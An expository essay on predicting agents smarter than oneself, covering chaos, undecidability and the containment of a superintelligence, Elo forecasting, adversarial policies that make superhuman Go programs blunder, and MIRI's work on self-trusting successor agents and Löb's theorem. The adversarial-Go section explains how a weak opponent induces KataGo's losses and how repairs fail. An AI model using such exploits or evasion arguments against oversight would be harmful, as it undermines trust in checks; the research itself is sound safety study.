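Some things are unpredictable for everyone, however intelligent. AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates this with a simplified game of pinball in which a ball bounces among three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimeters, and the gap L between disks is 5 centimeters. A small error in predicting where the ball strikes a disk makes the predicted angle of the bounce wrong too, and the error in position grows as the ball crosses the gap. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5.

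Suppose someone knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10^−10 meters. After 12 bounces the uncertainty is 5^12 times larger, or about 2.4 centimeters, which is more than the radius of a disk. The person can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Thinking harder would not help, because they lack information about where the ball started, and quantum mechanics limits how much of it anyone can have.

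In chess, no such information is missing, because both players can see the whole board. The program's next move follows from its code and the position, and the weaker player just hasn't worked it out. A better player, or the same player with more time, can get closer to the answer. The limit in Vinge's Principle therefore depends on the particular predictor and machine, whereas the limit in pinball applies to every predictor.

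An expert's pinball game may be easier to predict than a beginner's. Professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it out of the parts of the table where nobody can predict its path.

A program that picks its moves by rolling dice is also hard to predict, but studying chess would not help anyone guess the next roll. If Rybka had chosen its moves this way, players rated 2700 would have matched it no more often than players rated 1600. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the unpredictability of intelligence differs from that of a random number generator. The dice-rolling program would also lose nearly all its games, whereas people who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still expect it to win.

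### Why undecidability does not rule out a proof

Yampolskiy also cited Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that generalizes Turing's proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. For each such property, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

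Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the halting problem to argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that people cannot reliably contain a superintelligence. They imagined an algorithm that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether running the program would harm humans. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation from the world and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program harms humans exactly when T stops, so the imagined algorithm would also solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so none can correctly determine for every program whether running it would harm humans.

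The proof is correct, but it does not explain why people fail to predict a stronger player. A chess program that has to move before its clock runs out always stops, and anyone can determine its move by carrying out the computation. The limit also applies to a superintelligence, which could not solve the halting problem for every program any more than people can. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no machine that obeys the laws of physics can compute more than a Turing machine, the idealized computer that Turing used in his proof.

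The proof rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs. A designer does not need one, because they can choose a program they know how to reason about and write it together with a proof. One example is the method that Bellman, Held and Karp found for the round trip through 15 cities. They showed that it returns a shortest tour for every possible table of distances, and they did not have to predict what any of those tours would be.

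A designer can sometimes prove a useful property of a program even when part of it is too complicated to analyze. Suppose a chess programmer adds a final step that compares the chosen move with a list of legal moves. If the move is not on the list, or if the search has run out of time, the program plays the first move on the list. As long as the search cannot alter this step, the programmer can prove without analyzing the search that the program never makes an illegal move, but not that its moves will be good.

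Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how hard such questions are with busy beavers. These are very small programs for a Turing machine that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape and then stop. The best one known with five states, or internal settings, took 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state programs behaved so irregularly that nobody had proved whether they would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case and showed that no five-state program runs longer before stopping. People were able to solve these particular cases even though the general problem is undecidable.

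Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledged that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argued that such verification could not help with a superintelligence, because it would be written in a language capable of expressing any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because programmers write most ordinary software in such languages, including programs simple enough for anyone to check. The point about input is more serious, because a proof about a machine's effects on the world also needs an accurate description of the world.

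Fox reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He found that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether one can decide if an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, so the task is not necessarily impossible. He added that proofs may be feasible for particular systems and properties, such as whether people can switch a system off.

Yampolskiy's proof shows only that people cannot foresee every action of a smarter system. He concluded from this that AI can never be 100% safe, but that would follow only if nobody could prove a system safe without foreseeing its actions. The tour and chess programs are counterexamples to that as a general rule, though they are far easier cases than the one he had in mind. Fox notes that certainty about any machine requires a mathematical proof based on precise descriptions of both the machine and the desired property.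 "Legal move" and "shortest tour" have exact definitions, but nobody has yet written one for "does not harm humans".

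## Why the outcome can be predicted when the actions cannot

A chess fan who cannot guess Garry Kasparov's next move may still be right to bet on him. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what such a fan knows, using the example of Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays far worse than either, so he could only guess the next move by looking for the best one he could find himself. In any given position, he would guess the same move for both players. His belief that Kasparov is better doesn't change the moves he expects, so it is not obvious what the belief does lead him to expect.

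He answered that the belief is about how the game ends. Under the rules, every final position is a win for Kasparov, a draw or a win for Mr. G. Calling Kasparov the better player means putting more probability on the positions where he wins. The forecast is vague because each outcome covers a vast number of positions, but unlike a statement of total ignorance, it can turn out wrong.

By the Elo formula, if Kasparov's rating is 200 points higher than Mr. G's, his expected score is 0.76 per game. A single loss would be weak evidence against that figure, but an even score after 100 games would be strong evidence, because Kasparov should have about 76 points by then and luck rarely shifts the total by more than 10.

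Someone who comes to believe that an agent is more capable becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final outcome. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives this state of mind its name. When a club chess player faces an equal, each has an expected score of 0.5, and the result is hard to predict. An opponent rated 400 points higher has an expected score of 0.91, and one rated 1,200 points higher has an expected score of 0.999.

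Yudkowsky's other example is a ride to the airport. A visitor to an unfamiliar city accepts a lift from a local friend. At each intersection, the visitor cannot predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on. Ten such intersections allow 59,049 sequences of turns, but the visitor is still confident of reaching the airport.

People often predict things by working forward from the present, and sometimes they can take a shortcut. If a coin starts out showing heads and turns over once a minute, they can tell that it will show heads after 100 minutes without working through each minute. The same shortcut also works for minute 37. The visitor's forecast is odder because it works for the end of the ride but for none of the turns, and it does not depend on where the ride begins.

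The prediction depends on the friend, who has to want the visitor to catch the flight, plan well enough to get there and know the city. Skill alone is not enough, since a friend who thought the flight left tomorrow might drive just as skillfully to a restaurant. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with two generals on opposite sides of a war, who may both be very able but are trying to bring about different results. Knowing that an agent is capable therefore helps someone predict the outcome only if they also know its goal.

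### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A forecast of the result is more than the forecasts of the moves added together. Arbital shows this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. The example relies on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the things they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

Calibration takes little knowledge. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, a forecaster who gives each of them 5% is certain to be calibrated, because Deep Blue will play exactly one of the 20. Scoring forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened rewards knowledge. Under that rule, the 5% forecast loses 4.3 bits per move, while a forecast that gave the actual move 50% loses 1 bit. Scoring forecasts in direct proportion to that probability would encourage exaggeration. Someone who thinks an outcome is 80% likely would score 0.68 on average by saying so, and 0.8 by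 claiming to be certain.

Suppose a club player assigns calibrated probabilities to Deep Blue's next move in every position, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. On every turn, the player has exactly the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's. But the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

How much better Deep Blue plays than RandomBlue depends on the player's forecasts. If the player gives every legal move the same chance, RandomBlue moves completely at random and almost anyone can beat it. Better forecasts make RandomBlue stronger, and perfect ones would make it play exactly like Deep Blue. But a club player cannot recognize every bad move, so even sensible forecasts will give some probability to blunders, and the risk accumulates over a game. If blunders receive a total probability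 of 5% on each turn, RandomBlue will blunder at least once in 87% of 40-move games.

A surprising move should also change the player's expectations in opposite directions, depending on which machine played it. If Deep Blue plays a move that the player had given a 2% chance, it does so because its search scored that move above every alternative, including the one the player thought best. The move is probably stronger than it looked, so the player should expect the rest of the game to go worse. RandomBlue would have chosen the same move at random, so the player would still have good reason to think it poor and should expect to win sooner.

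A Go match in July 2026 included a surprise of this kind. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, was given a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points, against KataGo, a program much stronger than any human. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that KataGo's second move was one that people seldom play. Shin judged it to be a mistake of about one point, but it made his month of preparation useless, and he lost. The move did not decide the game by itself, since the estimated chances turned against Shin only at move 103. It was still a bad sign for him, even if he was right that it was slightly inferior.

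### Why perfect reasoning would close the gap

A player with logical omniscience, the idealized ability to know at once everything that follows from what one knows, could not expect different results from Deep Blue and RandomBlue. The probability of a complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. Once the player has settled how to reply in every position, the forecasts for the machine's moves therefore fix the probability of every possible game. The machine's chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities of the games it wins. Since the forecasts are the same for both machines, the player must give both the same chance of winning.

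Real players never notice the conflict because chess has too many possible games for anyone to do this sum. A simplified case shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that on each of 40 turns the machine has two moves that look equally good to the player, but one of them loses. The player assigns each move a 50% probability, yet trusts Deep Blue to avoid the losing one every time. RandomBlue has a 1 in 2^40 chance of avoiding all 40 losing moves, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion.

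The position on the board already determines which of the two moves loses. A logically omniscient player would know which one it is and put all the probability on the other move. RandomBlue, drawing its moves from that forecast, would then play the sound move every time too, and the two machines would get the same results.

The airport ride differs from chess because the visitor lacks information as well as time to think. Even a visitor who reasoned perfectly could not predict the turns without a map. The friend's turns fit the streets because the friend knows them. A driver who drew each turn at random from the visitor's forecasts would lack that knowledge and would probably get lost. Chess has no hidden information, so only the limits of the player's reasoning prevent the player from predicting the moves.

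### Pinballs and thermostats

Commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that intelligence is special in making an outcome predictable when the path to it is not. One of them, Nominull, pointed out that nobody can easily calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everyone knows that gravity, which isn't intelligent, will bring it to the hole at the bottom.

One commenter replied that people do reason about the ball's path, but too quickly to notice. The ball can roll downward from almost any point, and the forecast would change if someone raised the hole or put a barrier around it. Another commenter observed that gravity does not let water flow uphill a little to flow downhill a lot later. A chess player does something similar when giving up a piece now to win 20 moves later.

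The most useful reply described a simpler machine, in which a ball runs through tubes and goes left or right at random at each fork. Someone who knows the probabilities at each fork can prove from them that the ball will reach the bottom. To predict that Kasparov will win, one has to know that he is trying to win, as well as the probabilities of his moves. The RandomBlue comparison provides a test of this difference. An imitation ball that took each fork with the forecast probabilities would still reach the bottom, but an imitation Kasparov that drew its moves from a club player's forecasts would lose to the real one.

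A confident prediction of the outcome is also less informative when the target is broad. Another commenter had suggested that nature optimizes for entropy (roughly, disorder). The reply was that a person who is 99.9999% sure of landing in a class that holds 99.9999% of all states knows nothing. Landing in that class represents almost zero bits of optimization power.

A commenter named Richard raised a better objection. He told Yudkowsky to learn control theory, the study of systems that adjust their own behavior to hold something steady. If Richard sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He saw nothing mysterious in this, or in Kasparov and the driver. In each case the system adjusts its actions to produce the result, so the result stays the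 same while the actions vary with circumstances.

Unlike the pinball, the thermostat passes the test. If the heating came on at random, as often as Richard would expect for the time of day, the room would go cold whenever the weather was worse than he had expected. So a very simple device can have predictable results and unpredictable actions. Another commenter answered that Richard was making Yudkowsky's own point, that people do not predict the effects of intelligence by simulating it step by step. Richard replied that they do not predict many unintelligent things that way either. For instance, astronomers can calculate a planet's future position without calculating the positions in between, by fitting an orbit to their observations and correcting it for the pull of other bodies.

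Richard was right that the effect does not require intelligence, and his explanation removes the mystery without weakening the forecast. But a thermostat does not outperform its owner. Anyone who can read the thermometer knows whether the heating should be on, whereas a club player cannot tell from the board what Deep Blue will do. A heating engineer can also work out when the thermostat will fail, because the heater's power and how fast the room loses heat determine the coldest weather in which the room will stay at 20°C. Richard had no such calculation for Kasparov and relied on Kasparov's record of beating other masters.

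### Predicting a chess computer from its goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described a similar way of predicting chess machines decades earlier. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguished three stances an opponent can take toward a chess computer. From the physical stance, the opponent traces the machine's electrical state using the laws of nature, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program's instructions step by step, assuming the machine does not break down. Dennett wrote that the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their own designers to predict this way.

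That leaves what Dennett called the intentional stance. The opponent assumes that the computer is well designed for its goal, considers what information the computer has, and works out the most rational move. Dennett argued that treating the computer as if it had beliefs and desires gives usable predictions when nothing else does, but he did not claim that it really has them. He also argued that people can switch stances as it suits them. An engineer repairing the same machine, for example, would go back to the physical stance.

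In Dennett's example, the opponent uses the computer's goal to predict its moves, which requires finding the best move. Dennett listed this as one of the method's weaknesses, since the opponent may be worse at finding it than the computer. Yudkowsky makes the same assumptions about goal and competence but uses them to predict only which side will win. The opponent can make that prediction without knowing the best move.

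Both kinds of prediction fail if the design is worse than the opponent assumes. Dennett called his predictions "very precarious" for this reason, and noted that nobody can foresee from the Intentional stance where a design weakness will show up. The opponent therefore needs some reason to assume good design. For living things, Dennett offered natural selection, which removes badly designed ones. For a chess computer, the only evidence until a flaw appears is its record. Dennett wrote that people start with a high opinion of the computer's rationality and lower it wherever its play reveals flaws.

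### Go programs that lose to weak players

The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and another program, KataGo, later beat ELF OpenGo. Any Go player would have expected KataGo to beat an opponent that loses to human amateurs.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) produced an opponent for which that forecast is wrong. It beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games. KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and they estimate that this makes it much stronger than the best humans. The opponent does not play Go well and loses to amateurs, but it leads KataGo into a blunder that people would avoid, often the loss of a large group of stones arranged in a ring.

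KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it still lost 72% of its games when searching 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at that setting, so the true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

KataGo's own forecasts also failed. For most of a typical lost game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The rule about surprising moves would have misled spectators too. Anyone who trusted KataGo as club players trust Deep Blue would have seen it leave a large group in danger and concluded that the group was safe for some reason too deep for them to see, when it was about to be captured.

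People can exploit the weakness too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the games and then, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions of this kind. By May 2023 the original opponent could no longer win any of 50 test games. Wang and colleagues then adapted the opponent, and it won 47% of 400 games against the repaired program.

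Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was later versions of KataGo that had trained on more of these positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which the program learned to beat an opponent and then faced an improved one. The third was a new program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual type caused the weakness. The table shows how often each version lost to an opponent adapted to it. The last column is the number of positions the program examined per move.

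| Program | Source | Losses | Positions per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Wang and colleagues | 97.3% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tseng and colleagues | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Tseng and colleagues | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of repair | Tseng and colleagues | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Tseng and colleagues | 78% | 65,536 |

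The repairs worked against opponents that the program had already met. After the nine rounds, for instance, it lost only a few percent of its games to earlier opponents. The repairs did not work against new opponents, even though most of these used variations of the same trick, all of which people find about equally easy to defend against. One new opponent exploited a different weakness and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, although it won less often when KataGo searched longer. The introduction to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists KataGo's exploitable weaknesses among the imperfections of superhuman programs.

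KataGo is still likely to beat someone who plays ordinary Go. Its record came from games against people and programs that were trying to play well, and it remains a good guide to such games. The mistake was to assume that the record would hold against every possible opponent. A heating engineer can calculate the weather in which a thermostat will stop working, but nobody could calculate the conditions in which KataGo would fail. Its weakness went unnoticed for about three years of public use, until researchers looked for one.

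Even in ordinary play, the forecast depends on the conditions. Before the 2026 match, Shin told reporters that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", but that a three-stone head start would give him the advantage. He chose to start with two. Many experts thought winning even one of the three games would be a success, and some analysts had suggested a human might need six stones. He lost the first game and won the other two, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports.

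Before the last game, Shin's head start gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning. Programs like KataGo learn to make such estimates by playing against themselves, so the estimates apply better to two equally strong players than to a human facing a machine. Shin had begun the first game with about the same advantage and lost. After winning the match, he said he still was not confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

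## Trusting a system without foreseeing its choices

A record like KataGo's covers only situations the system has already encountered. A designer would not have to rely on a record if they could show from the program itself that its choices will serve the goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, studied a version of this problem in which a program must decide whether to build a more capable successor or rewrite itself into one.

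Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, chose this case because people may never design a superintelligence directly, and may instead build a less capable system that creates one. The result would then depend on how well that system judges its successor. It cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, because by Vinge's Principle a successor it could check that thoroughly would not be smarter. It has to judge the successor in more general terms, which Soares and Fallenstein call Vingean reflection. They think existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but not that an artificial general will run a whole war well.

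*Vingean Reflection*, a paper by the same two researchers that MIRI announced in *New report* (2015), argues that the usual model of a rational agent ignores this limit. That model picks the action with the best expected result, assuming that the agent will also act as well as possible later. To calculate this, the agent has to work out its best action in every later situation before taking its first action. MIRI's researchers turned to formal proof instead, because a proof can cover actions that nobody has listed. They doubted that real systems would ever base all their behavior on proofs, but considered proof the best available model of this kind of reasoning.

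### Approving actions that nobody has listed

Suppose a program acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is considering whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule. Let Does(a) mean that the successor takes action a, and Safe(a) that taking action a serves the goal. The program needs to prove

∀a: Does(a) → Safe(a),

where ∀a means "for every action a". As with the tour program, the proof doesn't require a list of what the successor will do. It has two steps. Here □ means "there is a proof that".

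1. ∀a: Does(a) → □Safe(a). The successor takes only actions that it has proved safe.
2. ∀a: □Safe(a) → Safe(a). Any action with a proof of safety really is safe.

The program can establish step 1 by finding the part of the successor's code that blocks every action without a valid proof. Step 2 is about the proof system, the axioms and rules that the successor reasons with. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that giving a second agent general permission to act is harder than endorsing its judgment about one action, because the first agent has to affirm in advance that every such judgment will be correct.

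Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, described such a design, which has three parts. A fallback policy supplies a default action, such as doing nothing. A suggester, which may be very clever and need not be trustworthy, searches for a better one. A verifier accepts the suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that its expected utility, the average value of its possible results, is at least as high as the fallback's. As long as everything the proof system proves is true, the program does at least as well as the fallback, however the suggester works.

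### Löb's theorem

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modeled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar ones in turn. They called this tiling because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to build such an agent fails because of Löb's theorem (1955).

Let T be a proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. Löb's theorem is that if T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T can already prove φ. In symbols, with T ⊢ meaning "T proves",

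if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Surprisingly, even a reliable system cannot prove in general that its own proofs are correct, because it cannot prove □φ → φ for any statement φ that it never proves. For example, suppose φ is the false statement 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

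The proof of Löb's theorem constructs a self-referential statement ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. If ψ has a proof, then so does "if ψ has a proof, then φ", because the two are equivalent. T can also check the proof of ψ, and so prove that ψ has one. Putting these together gives a proof of φ. T can follow this argument, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
2. Combining this with the assumption, T proves □ψ → φ.
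3. That is equivalent to ψ, so T has proved ψ.
4. T can therefore prove □ψ, and from step 2 it then proves φ.

Suppose the successor uses the same proof system as the program that builds it. To trust the successor, the program has to prove □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action a. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove Safe(a) for every action, including disastrous ones. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so a program that uses one cannot prove the implication for every action. It therefore cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

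*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem extends beyond mathematical proof to standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie many models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics become inconsistent once they allow statements that refer to themselves. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

### A button that nobody presses

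Adding the missing assumption can go wrong, even though it seems reasonable. Fallenstein and Soares show how with an example they call the procrastination paradox. A program's only goal is for somebody to press a certain button at some point, no matter when. At each step, the program can press the button or leave everything as it is.

The program can prove that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later. Because it trusts its later proofs, it concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the program never presses the button. A program that used only the standard axioms of set theory could not justify waiting and would press the button immediately. The Löbian obstacle prevents this mistake, though it also blocks many harmless changes.

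The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each generation a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A program that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the assumption that T₆ is reliable. After seven rewrites, the program uses T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. Fallenstein and Soares did not find this approach satisfactory.

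They considered another result more promising. There is an infinite sequence of proof systems in which each can prove the next one sound, but only for statements of a certain form. An example is "for every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by time t", which can be checked separately for each t. The claim that someone will eventually press a button does not have this form, since no check at a particular time can refute it. A program therefore cannot use this limited trust to justify putting off pressing the button forever.

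Another approach, model polymorphism, lets every generation use the same proof system. Roughly speaking, the system refers to an unspecified level in a hierarchy, and each agent trusts its successor's proofs one level further down. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements the idea in a proof checker. The implementation requires assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which are infinite numbers so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist.

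Abram Demski's *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, written after a MIRI workshop, summarizes the remaining difficulties. Model polymorphism avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but an agent that uses it trusts copies of itself only about future decisions. Agents that rely on an endless sequence of proof systems must rewrite themselves at every step because they cannot approve of staying the same.

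An agent may be unable to trust even its own notes. Suppose it proves a theorem, writes it in a notebook, and reads the entry later. It can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but by Löb's theorem it cannot in general conclude from this that the theorem is true. Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "this has a proof" as if it were "this is true", without adding the second statement to its beliefs. According to Demski's summary, this solves the notebook problem but not the original one.

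### Trust from outside the system

People do not usually worry about Löb's theorem when they rely on a proof. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that anyone who uses a logic must already believe, from outside it, that the logic is reliable. An agent with this belief could accept another agent's proofs in the same logic, which would remove the obstacle.

This describes a human designer well. An engineer who has reasons to trust a proof checker does not need it to prove its own reliability. But a program's outside belief has to affect what the program does. If the program uses the belief to conclude that actions are safe, the belief is part of its reasoning, and the question is whether the program can trust a successor that reasons with the same belief. The button example also does not depend on any particular logic, only on a program that trusts its later reasoning enough.

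A designer can avoid much of the difficulty by not letting the machine replace the part that approves changes. Weaver noted that a designer might restrict which parts of the code a machine may rewrite in itself. In a 2026 paper, the computer scientist Amin described a similar arrangement for current AI. A language model proposes a change to a program and a proof that the change preserves certain properties, and a small checker accepts or rejects the proposal. The designer has to trust the checker and the statement of the properties, but not the language model. This allows much less than unlimited self-improvement, but it lets designers use suggestions they could not have predicted.

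### Trusting later opinions

Proofs are too demanding for most decisions, so a reasoner usually has to act on probabilities, including probabilities about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help with the mathematical ones because it assumes logical omniscience. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the definition of π, so the theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

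*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time, while a slower process proves theorems. It treats each probability as the price at which traders can buy or sell a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

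For example, suppose a reasoner keeps assigning a 30% chance that the next distant digit of π is a 7. If 7 turns up about a tenth of the time, a trader can sell shares that pay $1 on a 7 for 30 cents each and make an average of about 20 cents per share. A logical inductor cannot keep losing money this way forever, so it must eventually assign a probability of about 10%, provided there is no quick way to predict the digits.

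Logical inductors also learn to trust their future opinions. Let Pₙ be the probabilities on day n, and let m be a later day. The result is roughly that

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) ≥ p) ≳ p.

The vertical bar means "given that", and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". If the reasoner learned today that it would later give φ a probability of at least 80%, it would give φ about 80% or more now. It can defer to its later judgment without knowing what it will work out in the meantime.

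An exact version would fail for statements such as "on day m, this statement will have a probability below 50%". If its probability on that day is at least 50%, the statement is false, so today's probability given that fact should be zero, but the exact version would require at least 50%. Logical inductors avoid the contradiction because they have only what *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls "limited-precision access" to their future beliefs. Their probabilities for such statements settle so close to 50% that no trader can profit from guessing whether they will be above or below it.

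Garrabrant and colleagues consider the algorithm impractical. It uses computing power inefficiently, and its guarantees are about the long run, with poor limits on how long that takes. It also doesn't make decisions. It gives a reasoner grounds to trust its own later judgment about facts, but doesn't address whether a later system will use that judgment for the same purpose.

### Agents that have no reason to rewrite themselves

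*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in terms of decisions. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The definition also covers an agent's trust in its own later decisions.

Many agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, half of $100 minus half of $10. But after heads, an agent that considers only its present situation will keep the $10. Before the flip, it would therefore prefer to rewrite itself so that it pays.

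Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict by having the agent choose the response that would have been best to commit to in advance. Demski and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent using a version of this theory always rates some alternative at least as highly as modifying itself. In one of the proofs, the agent does not know what it will do later, only that the same decision rule will produce the action.

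The assumptions are strong, and Demski and colleagues call their results sketches. Each modification can change only one response to one observation. More seriously, before the agent knows its later action, it must estimate that action's value at least as highly as it would if it knew the action. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates Vinge's Principle. They hope to extend such theorems to people's trust in AI systems, but say the work is far from offering practical advice.

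### Adopting someone else's probabilities

Philosophers have studied a related question, which is when a person should adopt another's opinions without knowing in advance what they are. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle for a person's own future opinions. Philosophers apply the same form to experts. If π stands for the person's probabilities and P for the expert's, the principle is

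π(A | P(A) = x) = x.

A person who defers to a weather forecaster in this way will put the chance of rain at 70% once they learn that the forecaster does, whatever they thought before.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that the reflection principle is too strict, because experts may be unsure how good their own opinions are. One example has two possible situations, *a* and *b*. The expert's probability for *a* is 70% if *a* is the real situation and 40% if *b* is. Anyone who knows this and hears "70%" can infer that *a* is the real situation and should be certain of it, but under the reflection principle they should be only 70% sure.

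One proposed repair is to adopt the opinion that the expert would have after learning what their own opinion was. In the example, the expert would become certain of a, and so would the person deferring to them. But this repair permits deference to an expert who is always wrong. Suppose the expert gives the real situation a probability of only 20%, whichever it is. If they learned their own opinion, they would work out the truth, so deferring to them satisfies the repaired principle, even though they would lose every bet they made on their original opinion.

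Dorst and colleagues propose that people defer to an expert when they would prefer to make any decision using the expert's probabilities instead of their own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The corresponding condition on probabilities is total trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E_π(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t,

where E_π is the person's estimate and E_P the expert's. If the person learns only that the expert's estimate is at least t, their own estimate should be at least t too. Dorst and colleagues proved that this condition is equivalent to preferring the expert's probabilities for every decision. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own by any reasonable measure.

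The case of two options shows why the condition works. Let X be how much better the first option is than the second. The expert's probabilities favor the first option when E_P(X) is at least 0. Under total trust, the person also expects the first option to be at least as good in those cases. The same argument applies to the second option with the sign of X reversed. The person therefore expects to do at least as well by delegating as by choosing either option in advance.

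For example, suppose a landowner can drill a well or leave the land alone. Drilling gains $40,000 if there is water and loses $60,000 if there is not. The landowner thinks water is 50% likely, so drilling would lose $10,000 on average, and they would not drill. A program can study the site and will report either a 70% or a 30% chance of water, each equally likely. The landowner believes the program is too cautious, and that there is water 80% of the time when it reports 70% and 20% when it reports 30%.

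If the program reports a 70% chance of water, its estimate of the gain from drilling is 0.7 × $40,000 − 0.3 × $60,000, or $10,000, so it drills. The landowner's own estimate in that case is higher, at $20,000. If the program reports 30%, its estimate is a loss, so it doesn't drill. Delegating is therefore worth $10,000 on average, half of $20,000, while deciding alone is worth nothing. The landowner can work this out without knowing which report the program will give. Total trust about water holds here even though the reflection principle fails, since the landowner would not adopt the program's 70% as their own opinion.

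An overconfident program may not deserve the same trust. Suppose it reports 90% or 10% when the true rates are 80% and 20%. For the well above, delegating is still worth $10,000. But if success gains only $15,000 and failure loses $85,000, the program will drill when it reports 90%, because the expected gain at that rate is $5,000. At the true rate of 80%, the landowner should expect to lose $5,000. Delegating this decision would cost them $2,500 on average across both reports, so total trust fails.

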